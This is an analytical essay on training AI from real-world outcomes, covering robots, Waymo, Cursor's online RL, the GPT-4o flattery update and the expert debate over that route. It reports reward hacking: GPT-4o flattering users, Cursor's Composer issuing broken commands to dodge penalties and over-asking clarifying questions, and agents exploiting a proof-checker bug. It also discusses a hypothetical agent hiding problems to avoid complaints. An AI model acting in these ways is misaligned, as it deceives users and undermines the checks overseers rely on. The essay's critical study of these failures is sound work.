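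Researchers could combine patient databases with randomized trials by training a model on records up to a certain year and then having it predict the results of trials reported later. Trials whose results contradicted medical guidelines would be the most informative, because a model that had only learned which patients get which drug would fail to predict them.

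## Systems that learn in use: cars, robots and assistants

Robots, driverless cars and chatbots constantly take actions, unlike weather models, which only make forecasts. The companies that run these products can record what happens after each action and train on it. Of existing systems, these are the closest to the agents that Silver and Sutton describe, although none of them learns from outcomes alone.

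### A robot that practises

The company Physical Intelligence builds models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most models of this kind learn by imitation. A person steers the robot's arms by remote control, and the model learns to reproduce the movements. According to Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), this easily gets a robot to succeed half the time, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard. A slightly misplaced grip can put the robot in a situation the demonstrations didn't cover, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake. Small error rates also compound over a long task, so a robot that gets each of 70 movements right 99% of the time completes the whole task only about half the time.

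*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes Recap, the company's method for continuing to train a model on the robot's own attempts. The model first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot then attempts a task, such as making an espresso, and a person records whether it succeeded. The attempt loses one point for each time step and many more if it fails, so a quick success scores best.

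An attempt takes 5 to 15 minutes, and the robot receives 50 commands a second, so even a short attempt contains about 15,000 commands and only one verdict. To work out which commands mattered, Amin and colleagues train a second network, the value function V, to predict the remaining score from what the cameras show. In an attempt that is going well, this is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action at time t is

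A<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub> + … + r<sub>t+N−1</sub> + V(o<sub>t+N</sub>) − V(o<sub>t</sub>)

where o<sub>t</sub> is the camera view at time t and each r is the reward for one step. Suppose V predicts 300 more steps when the robot reaches for the coffee holder. If it predicts 230 more steps 50 steps later, the advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, so the robot is ahead of schedule. If the robot has gripped the holder at a bad angle and V now predicts 400 more steps, the advantage is −150. The bad grip gets the blame, even though the robot won't fail until it tries to insert the holder.

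The model then trains on both good and bad actions, each labelled in text as having a positive or negative advantage. In use, the robot always receives the positive label. This is like giving a chess model the words "White wins" and then asking for White's moves. The same method fails in medicine because robust patients do well whatever the doctor prescribes. Subtracting V(o<sub>t</sub>) removes much of that problem, because a shirt that starts out nearly folded already has a high value. Anything important that the cameras can't see could still mislead the model.

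The robot improved after a fairly small amount of practice:

| Task | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, without human corrections | Success above 90% after the first round; 50% more shirts per hour after the second |
| Assembling boxes | Two rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with human corrections | About 90% success at folding and labelling; speed fell in the first round and doubled in the second |
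| Folding a T-shirt with the collar centered and facing up | Two rounds of 600 attempts, without human corrections | 97% success from a starting position where the earlier model often failed |

When making espresso and handling more varied laundry, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as a version fine-tuned only on demonstrations and failed about half as often. It once made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

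Two comparisons suggest that the outcomes mattered, not just the amount of data. On one laundry task, a version trained on the demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's own attempts, did worse. A method that used all the same data but mostly copied the better attempts also did worse, producing a much slower robot.

The robot was correcting its own mistakes, though, not mistakes that people share. The main experiments compare only versions of the model, so they don't show whether it outperforms a skilled human operator. Amin and colleagues also trained a separate specialist model for each task and tested it where it had practised. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the scale claim, since the robot may have learned nothing about boxes from making espresso. People still had to judge the attempts, step in to correct the robot and reset the scene.

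Real-world data can also help without any outcome feedback. In a later experiment, Physical Intelligence expanded its pretraining with data from Weave, a company that makes laundry-folding robots. The robot then needed half as many human interventions per load. The final training was imitation, so the gain came from better examples rather than from a reward.

### Why substitutes for real data fall short

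Real robot data is slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers use simulations, videos of people, or recordings from handheld grippers instead. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, criticizes these substitutes in his essay *Sporks of AGI*. He compares them to a spork, a compromise that works poorly as both a spoon and a fork.

Levine argues that a substitute for real data teaches a robot only behavior that works in both the substitute setting and the real one, and only as long as the model treats the two as alike. A more powerful model is better at telling them apart, so less of what it learns from the substitute carries over. Engineers can hide the differences, for example by editing the human hand out of a video, but this also removes information the model could have used. Levine would supplement real data with substitutes.

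In a 2025 interview with Patel, he explained why simulators work better for pilots than for robots. A trainee pilot knows that the goal is to fly a real aircraft, so they pay attention to what will carry over. For a model trained on both simulated and real data, the two are just separate tasks to learn. He also argued that an agent gains no new information about the world by practicing in a simulation it made itself, though it can rehearse and compare possible actions there.

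One of Levine's papers complicates the essay's argument. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) trained robots with and without video of people doing the same tasks. The human video helped only when the model had already trained on sufficiently varied robot data. This is the opposite of what one would expect if powerful models simply got better at ignoring substitute data. It fits better with Levine's comment to Patel that a model with a good foundation in real data can make more use of everything else.

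A reader of Levine's essay asked what counts as real data, since a robot trained on remote-control demonstrations learns to solve problems as a person steering a robot would. By that standard, most of today's "real-world" robot data combines real physics with human choices. A model can learn from it how cloth moves, but not whether there is a better way to fold a shirt than the ones the operators tried. Another reader objected that tennis players build most of their skill in drills before they play strong opponents, so the practical question is how much real-world data a robot needs.

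### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless taxis have operated on a far larger scale than any of these robots. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

The human figure is adjusted upward because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. Austin was the exception,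 where Waymo's rate was higher.

These figures compare Waymo with an average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A system that perfectly imitated careful, sober drivers would also beat that average. So the record shows that the cars are safer than the average driver on these streets, but not that they understand traffic better than the best human drivers.

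The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has had more trouble. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had driven into construction zones. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A widely shared video also showed a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second such halt that year. California's restriction will last until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

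Good results on city streets evidently didn't guarantee good judgement around freeway roadworks. This sort of error can also fail to show up in a crash rate, because a car can drive into a closed lane many times before it hits anyone.

### What Waymo's cars learn, and where

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three sources of learning, including imitation and general knowledge from human text and images. For imitation, the company used to rely heavily on recordings of good human drivers. The general knowledge comes from a model trained using Google's Gemini. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, this model can suggest another route even when the lane is clear.

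The second source is simulation, where the driving model learns by reinforcement learning. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that replaying recorded traffic isn't enough, because the recorded cars don't react to the driving model. If it brakes, the car behind carries on. In Waymo's simulator, the other cars react, so the model can learn the consequences of its actions, provided the simulated drivers behave like real ones. Waymo (2026) has since introduced a simulator that generates artificial camera and lidar images (lidar measures distances with lasers), and its driving model has covered billions of virtual miles.

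The third source is records of driverless trips, which a separate model, the Critic, searches for poor driving. Waymo then generates a better alternative for each case, trains the driving model on it and tests the result in simulation. The driving model therefore learns from road experience largely through corrected examples. The Critic's standards, which cover safety, traffic law and passenger comfort, come from people.

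Waymo's crash record can't show how much each source contributes, because the published crash rates reflect the whole system. The driving model, the simulator and the Critic are built on one underlying model, so real-world driving can improve the simulator, and practice in the simulator then improves the driving. Lidar, detailed maps and a separate system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws also prevent crashes.

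Crashes are too rare to settle the question by removing one part and comparing crash counts. At its current rate of injury crashes, Waymo would have to drive each of two versions about 2.2 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference. It has recorded only about 180 such crashes in total. For the same reason, a driving model can't learn mainly from crashes and needs a Critic and a simulator to provide more frequent feedback.

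Waymo says there is no substitute for fully autonomous miles, because simulations and human supervisors may hide unusual situations. The company benefits from this claim because it has more of these miles than almost anyone, but the freeway incidents are consistent with the claim. The incidents also show a disadvantage of learning on the road instead of in a simulator, since the construction workers never agreed to take part.

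### A coding tool that learns what people accept

Assistants get feedback much faster than cars do. Cursor makes software for programmers. Its Tab model suggests the next edit to a program, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trains the model on programmers' responses to its suggestions.

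In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should suggest something only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Jackson and colleagues had to release each new version to users before continuing, because the method requires responses to the current model's own suggestions. Each step took about two hours.

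The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Assuming programmers worked as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer unwanted ones. The model had become better at predicting what programmers would accept, which is a useful part of a world model but concerns people's choices more than how programs behave.

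Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, which carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users are harder to simulate than computers, so they train on real users' reactions. They can release a new version every five hours. In a test that gave different users different versions, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The new version was also about 10% faster, which may itself have pleased users.

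An edit that stays in the code is a better signal than a click, because the programmer has usually run it. But Composer gets its feedback within about an hour, and a programmer may not discover a security hole for a year. Like blood pressure after six weeks, a kept edit is a real outcome, but it can fail to reflect the outcome that matters.

### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

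OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a likely cause of a model's flattery after an update. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w in the total reward and quality has weight 1 − w, the candid answer gets 0.8 − 0.2w and the flattering one gets 0.6 + 0.3w. The candid answer gets the higher reward as long as w is below 0.4. If w starts at 0.2, one change that adds 0.15 leaves the candid answer ahead, but two such changes raise w to 0.5 and put the flattering answer ahead. OpenAI has published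 no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so this explanation remains its early assessment.

A thumbs-up is a real outcome in that the user liked the answer. But people usually rate advice when they read it, before following it, so the rating is more like a panel of doctors approving a prescription than a patient reporting that a headache has gone. It measures what pleases people, and someone with high blood pressure may well be pleased to hear that the usual headache drug is safe for them, even if it isn't.

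OpenAI's checks before the release failed partly for the same reason. The company had tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, preferences and usage. A test based on approval can't detect that a model has become too good at winning approval. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' reactions.

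### How a check teaches the wrong thing

Flattery is one form of reward hacking, which can happen whenever the check that sets the reward is imperfect. Training makes whatever passes the check more likely, whether or not it does the task. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard programming problem. One solves it, and ten pass the tests without solving it. Ten of the eleven rewarded attempts are then cheats, so training mostly teaches cheating. On an easy problem that the model solves half the time, the same ten cheats would be only 2% of the rewarded attempts.

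This counts against the hypothesis, because a flawed check does the most harm on the hardest problems, where a model might go beyond what people know. In such cases the model's picture of the world may still be accurate, since the check is part of its environment and the model has learned correctly how the check responds, but it has learned little about the task.

Composer sometimes has to issue commands to read files or run programs, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid command. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example couldn't lower its reward. If success earned 1 point and failure lost 1, for instance, breaking the command would give a higher expected reward whenever the chance of success was below one half. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but Cursor wanted Tab to do nothing when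 it was likely to fail.

Composer's other way of exploiting its reward was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions instead. This looked like good behavior because asking is often sensible, but the reward gave the model no incentive to stop, and without intervention it would have edited less and less.

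Comparing how often models cheat can't show whether outcome training makes them less honest, because the same rate can have different causes. A model might cheat because its training rewarded cheating, because it picked up shortcuts from human text or because it misunderstood the instructions. A low rate could come from better checks, from training against cheating or from the model recognizing the test.

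### Countermeasures

Developers can repair the check once they notice a problem. Cursor began to count broken commands as failures and changed the reward for edits, and Jackson and colleagues report that this fixed the first problem and stabilized the second. They argue that real users make cheating easier to catch, because a programmer will complain if the code doesn't work, whereas in a simulation a cheating model gets a higher score. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. The GPT-4o update shows why that condition matters, since many users didn't complain about the update.

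A separate evaluation can also help, but only if it catches problems that the reward misses. Waymo built its Critic partly so that the driving model wouldn't be evaluating itself, and Cursor runs each new version of Composer through a fixed set of tests before release. OpenAI has added tests for flattery and now lets expert testers' concerns block a release even when the measurements look good. These steps are sensible, but none of the three companies has published a figure for how much reward hacking they prevent.

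Another common method penalizes the model for moving too far from its earlier behavior. Amin and colleagues give the general form, which they discuss as a way to keep training stable. Training maximizes the reward minus β times a measure of the distance between the new model π and a reference model π<sub>ref</sub>. The best solution gives each action a probability proportional to

π<sub>ref</sub>(a) · exp(A(a)/β)

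where A(a) is the action's advantage. Suppose a trick makes up one in 1,000 of the reference model's answers and earns one point more than the rest. With β = 0.25, its share rises to about 5%. With β = 0.1, it rises to about 96%. A strong enough penalty therefore holds reward hacking back.

But the formula applies equally to valuable discoveries and tricks. If the reference model learned from doctors and, in one of every 1,000 answers, advises patients to stop the blood pressure drug, a penalty that limits tricks to 5% also limits this advice to 5%, even when the reward correctly favors it. Using outcomes to correct errors that humans share therefore requires letting the model move away from human behavior and relying more on the quality of the reward.

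Silver and Sutton propose letting user feedback adjust the reward, which would split training into two levels. For a user who wants to get fitter, the agent would learn from a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, while the user's reports of satisfaction would gradually change how much each measure counted. A small amount of feedback could then guide a large amount of learning. If the agent began to increase steps at the expense of sleep, a tired user could correct it by reporting dissatisfaction.

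In this scheme, approval affects the agent only through measurements of what happened, which should make flattery less rewarding than it was for GPT-4o. But the top-level goal is still satisfaction, so a system could learn to favor whichever measurements make people feel they are doing well. Silver and Sutton give no experimental results for this idea. Cursor's staff do something similar by hand when they notice odd behavior and rewrite the reward, and their two repairs are modest evidence that the approach can work when someone notices the problem. But a patient on the blood pressure drug would have good readings and feel fine, so they would have no reason to ask the system to count deaths instead.

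## Expert judgement: is this a route to more advanced AI?

Robots, driverless taxis and coding assistants all learned from human data first and from outcomes later. Sutton thinks this order is wrong, but many of his colleagues think nothing else works. No experiment outside games has settled the question, so researchers are relying on judgement. Several of those with the firmest opinions have a commercial interest in the answer, because they run companies that depend on their being right.

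### Whether to start from human text

Sutton's opinion goes back to "The Bitter Lesson", his short 2019 essay. He argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while, but that general methods that improve with more computing power, such as search and learning, eventually did better. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They make good use of enormous computing power, but they get their knowledge from a finite internet, which he expects to hold them back.

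Patel told Sutton that supporters of language models also expect most future computing power to go into learning from experience, but with a language model as the starting point. Imitation gives the model a prior, or reasonable first guesses, so some of its attempts succeed and the reward can reinforce them. Suppose a task requires a specific ten-token command. A model that picks each token at random from 100,000 will produce the command about once in 10<sup>50</sup> attempts. A model trained on the manual might produce it half the time.

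Sutton conceded that human knowledge is not in principle a bad place to start, but said that in practice it has always turned out badly. He guessed that the cause is psychological, because researchers get locked into relying on human knowledge. This is a weak reason to expect language models to fail as a starting point, since the companies that build them already train them heavily on outcomes in mathematics and code and so don't seem to be locked in.

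Go is the best precedent for Sutton's view, since AlphaGo Zero beat a program that had first learned from human games. But even random play in Go produces a winner, whereas Cai and colleagues' language models needed a few worked solutions before reinforcement learning could improve them.

Sutton's answer to rare rewards is for an agent to learn from everything it senses. A baby waving its arms sees a result every moment, without having to succeed at anything. Patel replied that children also copy the people around them, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic. No hunter could work out alone how to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed, but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. He thinks researchers who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding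 human intelligence.

The seal hunters are a good example for both men. A young hunter who copies every step gets centuries of knowledge with little effort, but also copies any steps that are useless or harmful. To find the bad steps, somebody has to leave a step out and see what happens.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied to Sutton in October 2025 that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within hours because evolution has already given it most of what it needs. Nobody can rerun evolution on a computer, so Karpathy regards pretraining on text as a crude but practical substitute. I find this a persuasive defence of starting with some prior knowledge, but a less persuasive defence of getting that knowledge from text, because evolution was itself a form of learning from outcomes, in which the zebras that survived passed on their instincts.

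Sutton expects people to train one agent from experience and then copy it, so that not every agent has to start from nothing. He thinks copying will save far more effort than learning from people. If that works, the choice of starting point mainly affects the first agent. Human text would make that agent much cheaper to train, but its copies might inherit the errors in the text.

If Sutton is right, agents trained on little human data will overtake agents built on language models as computing power grows. Patel's view implies that the best general systems will keep a language model at their core, even after most of their training comes from outcomes. So far the leading general systems fit Patel's view, though hardly anyone has seriously tried the alternative.

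### Three companies betting against language models

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to reach superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six “cofounders”*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. This was Europe's largest ever seed round (a startup's first substantial investment). In June the company agreed to use Google Cloud's computing power to build what it calls "superlearners", according to Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*.

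It appears to have published no results, so its staff's earlier work is the best guide. Three of the six people who joined as "cofounders" had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the video game StarCraft II at the level of top players. AlphaStar started by imitating recordings of human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. StarCraft is more like the real world than Go is, because it has far more possible actions and a player sees only part of the map. The team's history therefore supports Patel's view at least as well as Sutton's. Another recruit, Lasse Espeholt, helped build Google's MetNet weather models, which learn from measurements.

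Sutton founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed in July 2026, after leaving John Carmack's startup Keen Technologies. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, describes the goal as an agent that never stops learning and uses only about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain needs, whereas a single leading AI chip draws roughly 1,000 watts. Sutton says that current deep-learning methods need "fundamentally new ideas", so Oak Lab is relying on better algorithms as well as a different source of data. Its investors include Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Amplify (Nichols, 2026, *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*), so Sequoia's interview with the founders is partly publicity for its own investment.

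Oak Lab also appears to have no results of its own yet. In the interview, Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, is "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backprop. This algorithm regularly resets a few little-used parts of the network. Published experiments showed mainly that this keeps a network able to learn new things. An agent that learns for years must also keep what it already knows, which is a different problem.

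Yann LeCun, who like Sutton has won the Turing Award, left Meta to found AMI Labs. He also thinks language models are the wrong foundation, but he relies mostly on predicting observations and much less on reward. Predicting every pixel of a video would waste effort on details such as the movement of leaves. LeCun's approach instead trains a network E to summarize each observation and a second network P to predict the next summary. In a simple version that includes actions, the loss is

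L = ‖P(E(x<sub>t</sub>), a<sub>t</sub>) − E(x<sub>t+1</sub>)‖²

where x<sub>t</sub> is the present observation and a<sub>t</sub> is the action. The networks could reduce this to zero by giving every observation the same summary, so the training also has to prevent that. At Meta, LeCun's colleagues trained a model of this kind on internet video and a small amount of robot data, and a robot arm could then use it to plan how to pick up and move objects. This supports learning from observations, though simple tasks with a robot arm are a long way from general intelligence.

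### Why progress might have to wait for deployment

All three companies need outcomes to learn from, and a computing contract can supply only simulated ones. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that the shortage of real outcomes will limit every AI company, including those that start from text. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed is arguing against the idea that AI systems will soon automate AI research inside a data centre and quickly become superhuman at everything else, though he warns that some of his claims are "bombastic".

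Reed assumes that skill at most things requires practice. AI systems are good at some tasks and strangely bad at others, which he attributes mostly to what they have practised. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. The company says one engineer typically spends a week building an environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed argues that if training on outcomes generalized well, engineers wouldn't have to fix failures one at a time.

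His next premise is that most tasks leave no usable record. Programmers share their code on websites like GitHub, and the code is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice instead. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he writes, referring to a round of startup funding. He compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. His example is the board game Dominion, which has plenty of strategy advice online. Claude can write well about the game but isn't great at playing it.

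He thinks simulation can't fill the gap, because an AI that has never seen a task done well can't tell whether its simulated practice is helping. As evidence, he cites SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept, so a model that scored 80% would produce acceptable fixes only a little over 40% of the time.

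His other reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Millions of buyers reveal what they want by what they buy, and often nobody, including the buyers, knows what that is before a product goes on sale. A simulator can't contain information that doesn't exist yet. Reed concludes that superhuman ability outside coding will come only as companies put AI to work throughout the economy and collect the results. An AI that improved itself in isolation would keep raising its benchmark scores without becoming much more useful.

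### How well the argument holds up

One reply is that future models will learn far more from each example, but Reed answers that this doesn't help if there are no examples. The blood pressure drug calculation supports his point even when there are a few. Telling a 10% risk from a 5% one takes 145 patients. Twenty would typically provide evidence of only about 1.5 to 1, and no algorithm can get more from the same deaths without other information, such as laboratory results or knowledge of similar drugs.

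But Reed overstates how often there are no examples. Companies have years of emails, sales records and engineering tests, which are missing from the training data because they are private. AI companies could reduce this part of the shortage by paying for the records and getting permission to use them. Reed partly accepts this, since he argues that organizations with valuable data have more power over AI companies than they realize. He also notes that a company could hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. This would be expensive, but the company wouldn't have to sell any AI to collect the data. The records would still go out of date, because AI changes the jobs it is used in.

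Sutton's answer for outcomes that take years is a value function, like the one that tracked the espresso-making robot's progress. A startup founder may wait ten years for a payoff, but if winning an important customer raises the predicted chance of success, that rise immediately reinforces the actions that won the customer. The agent needs some basis for that prediction, though, and if it has never seen a startup succeed or fail, it doesn't know whether the customer matters.

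Transfer between tasks would weaken Reed's case more, because a model that could apply what it learned in one job to another wouldn't need to practise both. Sutton's view of transfer is surprisingly close to Reed's. He told Patel that good transfer is "not anywhere" to be seen, and that when a network generalizes well, it is because researchers adjusted it until it did. Patel pointed out that language models have gone from simple sums to Olympiad mathematics. Sutton replied that this need not be generalization if a problem has only one solution.

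The evidence is mixed. Chandak and colleagues found that training a model on yes-or-no forecasts barely improved its open-ended ones, as Reed would expect. But Mantic beat the Metaculus community with models that nobody had specifically trained to forecast, so practice at the exact task isn't always necessary. However, forecasting from news articles is mostly reading and reasoning, and Reed already makes an exception for tasks that people do in text, so managing a factory would be a better test.

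A reader of Reed's post raised another possibility, based on grokking, in which a network fits its training examples for a long time without doing well on new ones, then suddenly starts getting the new ones right. If general ability works like this, deployment in a few easy industries might provide enough data to reach the threshold where it appears. Nobody knows where that threshold is, or whether there is one, so this possibility adds uncertainty to Reed's argument more than it answers it.

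### What a simulator can leave out

Investors are still paying for simulated practice. The startup Plato raised $16 million to build simulated jobs for AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a position paper, argues that the training environment matters as well as the algorithm, and that agents need deterministic environments, where the same action always has the same result. Such environments give clear feedback, but customers, patients and competitors aren't deterministic, so the environments that are easiest to learn from leave out much of what Reed is worried about.

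In the Sequoia interview, Sonya Huang gave driverless cars as a counterexample, because several newer companies trained their cars mostly in simulation and then adjusted them for real roads. Javed answered that large teams of engineers had built those simulators, found where they differed from real roads and corrected the differences. In other words, people learned from outcomes on real roads and built what they learned into the simulators.

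I think this answer supports a weaker conclusion than Reed's. An incomplete simulator can still be useful. If it correctly predicts nine in ten customer reactions, a model can practise on it and learn the rest from real customers, which takes far fewer real trials than starting from nothing. Human founders do something similar when they imagine how buyers will respond and then revise the product after the first sales. Hayek's argument shows that some real sales are necessary but not how many, and Reed's prediction of slow progress depends on the number being large.

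### Outcomes inside the data centre

AI research is the clearest exception to Reed's argument. When an AI system proposes a better training method, it can train a model and measure the result, which is a real outcome often available within hours. Reed accepts that coding is different and that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an estimate of how much AI assistance has already sped up research, which Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. If that is right, the year would have brought about 1.2 years' worth of progress without AI. Anthropic redacted the evidence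 that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

If the estimate is right, AI is speeding up at least the part of the process that Reed thinks it can. That wouldn't refute him, because he expects benchmark scores to rise quickly but doubts that they will carry over to work outside the laboratory.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that fully automated coding would lead within about a year to systems "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task" (quoted in Reed). According to *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026), the group now estimates that an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI improves AI, will start in 2027. On this view, a sufficiently capable system will learn a new job so quickly that its lack of practice hardly matters.

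Reed replies that an isolated laboratory can't develop such a learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This is his most original argument, but I don't think it is decisive. Researchers could hide some subjects from a model, let it learn them from small amounts of data, and measure which method learns fastest. That would be a real test of learning new subjects, though only subjects for which records exist.

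The two views imply different outcomes for the first year after AI research becomes automatic. If Reed is right, benchmark scores will rise faster than the results customers measure, and the gap will be widest in jobs where AI companies have deployed little. If the AI Futures Project is right, models will improve at all kinds of work, including jobs they have never done.

### Google DeepMind's list of bottlenecks

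Researchers at Google DeepMind take both possibilities seriously. In a November essay, *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) describes four routes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new methods, better coordination among many agents, and AI that improves itself. A longer report, *From AGI to ASI* by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), examines what might slow each route.

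Some of the bottlenecks the report describes are close to Sutton's and Reed's arguments. One is the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis from co-author Alexander Lerchner. He argues that a system trained on human concepts can recombine them but may lack people's ability to form new basic ones, such as force and causality. The report illustrates this with a hypothetical model trained on a huge amount of text from before Newton, and calls it highly improbable that the model could arrive at general relativity. Silver and Sutton's thought experiment is nearly the same, and neither has been tested.

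New concepts also have to match reality. An AI might propose a thousand biological mechanisms in an afternoon, but testing them in cells would still depend on how fast the cells grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate it would grow 100,000-fold in five years, but a trial that measures two-year survival would still take two years. If new concepts require such tests, Genewein and colleagues say, intelligence might grow only as fast as experimental science. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, similarly says that full self-improvement will require hardware that improves itself in the physical world.

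The report is more optimistic about a simple shortage of data. Models can search for better answers than they would normally give and then train on them, much as AlphaGo Zero did, and agents can gather new data by acting. The researchers therefore expect the shortage to slow progress but not stop it. They also point out that many AI systems working together might surpass human organizations even if no single system ever forms a new basic concept.

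They agree with Reed about measurement, arguing that self-improvement could stall or go wrong unless tests improve as fast as the systems they measure. They describe a case study in which agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread to other agents. So even in mathematics, where checking is supposed to be exact, a software flaw can lead to agents being rewarded for the wrong thing.

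The report treats all the bottlenecks as open research questions and doesn't say which will matter most. That caution seems reasonable to me. Its most useful point for learning from outcomes is that several routes could advance at once, so a company might make a lot of progress with text and simulation before the lack of real experiments held it back.

### Human values in human text

Some safety researchers would prefer to keep training AI mainly on human text even if a system could learn more from real-world outcomes. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone believes that models trained on human text pick up roughly human values along with the facts, and that a system trained on reward alone would lack those values.

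Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to lower its death rate. The system could do this by turning away patients who are likely to die. Many people have written that this is wrong, so a model trained on human text would probably reject the idea or never consider it. A system that had learned only from the death rate would have no basis for rejecting it. The hospital could add a penalty for turning patients away, but it would also have to think of every other bad shortcut.

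In a 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that learns as brains do, argued that writing a reward that would make a powerful agent care about people is an unsolved problem. He expects an agent trained on the rewards Silver and Sutton suggest to be indifferent to human welfare. People aren't a reassuring precedent, because human brains have innate social drives that an artificial agent would lack unless somebody built them in.

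The argument for text has limits. Human writing includes cruelty and prejudice, and the Polish model reproduced a hostile stereotype. A model can also describe good values without acting on them. Text's advantage shrinks as a company adds more training on outcomes, because each round moves the model further from the text it started with. Penalizing the model for moving away slows this, but it also suppresses good advice that people wouldn't give. The choice is therefore partly a trade-off between keeping human values and correcting human mistakes.

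Silver and Sutton see safety advantages in learning from experience. Unlike a fixed model, an agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change, for instance when equipment breaks or a new virus spreads. It could also detect when its behavior worries people and change that behavior. If its reward were wrong, users' reactions could gradually correct the reward before the harm became serious.

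That works for mistakes people can see. Many users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, so their reactions were part of the cause of the flattery. Byrnes also worries that an agent that is good at predicting people's reactions might find that hiding a problem avoids complaints as effectively as fixing it, and the correction would then train it to hide problems. Silver and Sutton themselves acknowledge that an agent that acts alone for long periods gives people fewer chances to intervene, and that one that has moved away from human ways of thinking may be harder to understand.

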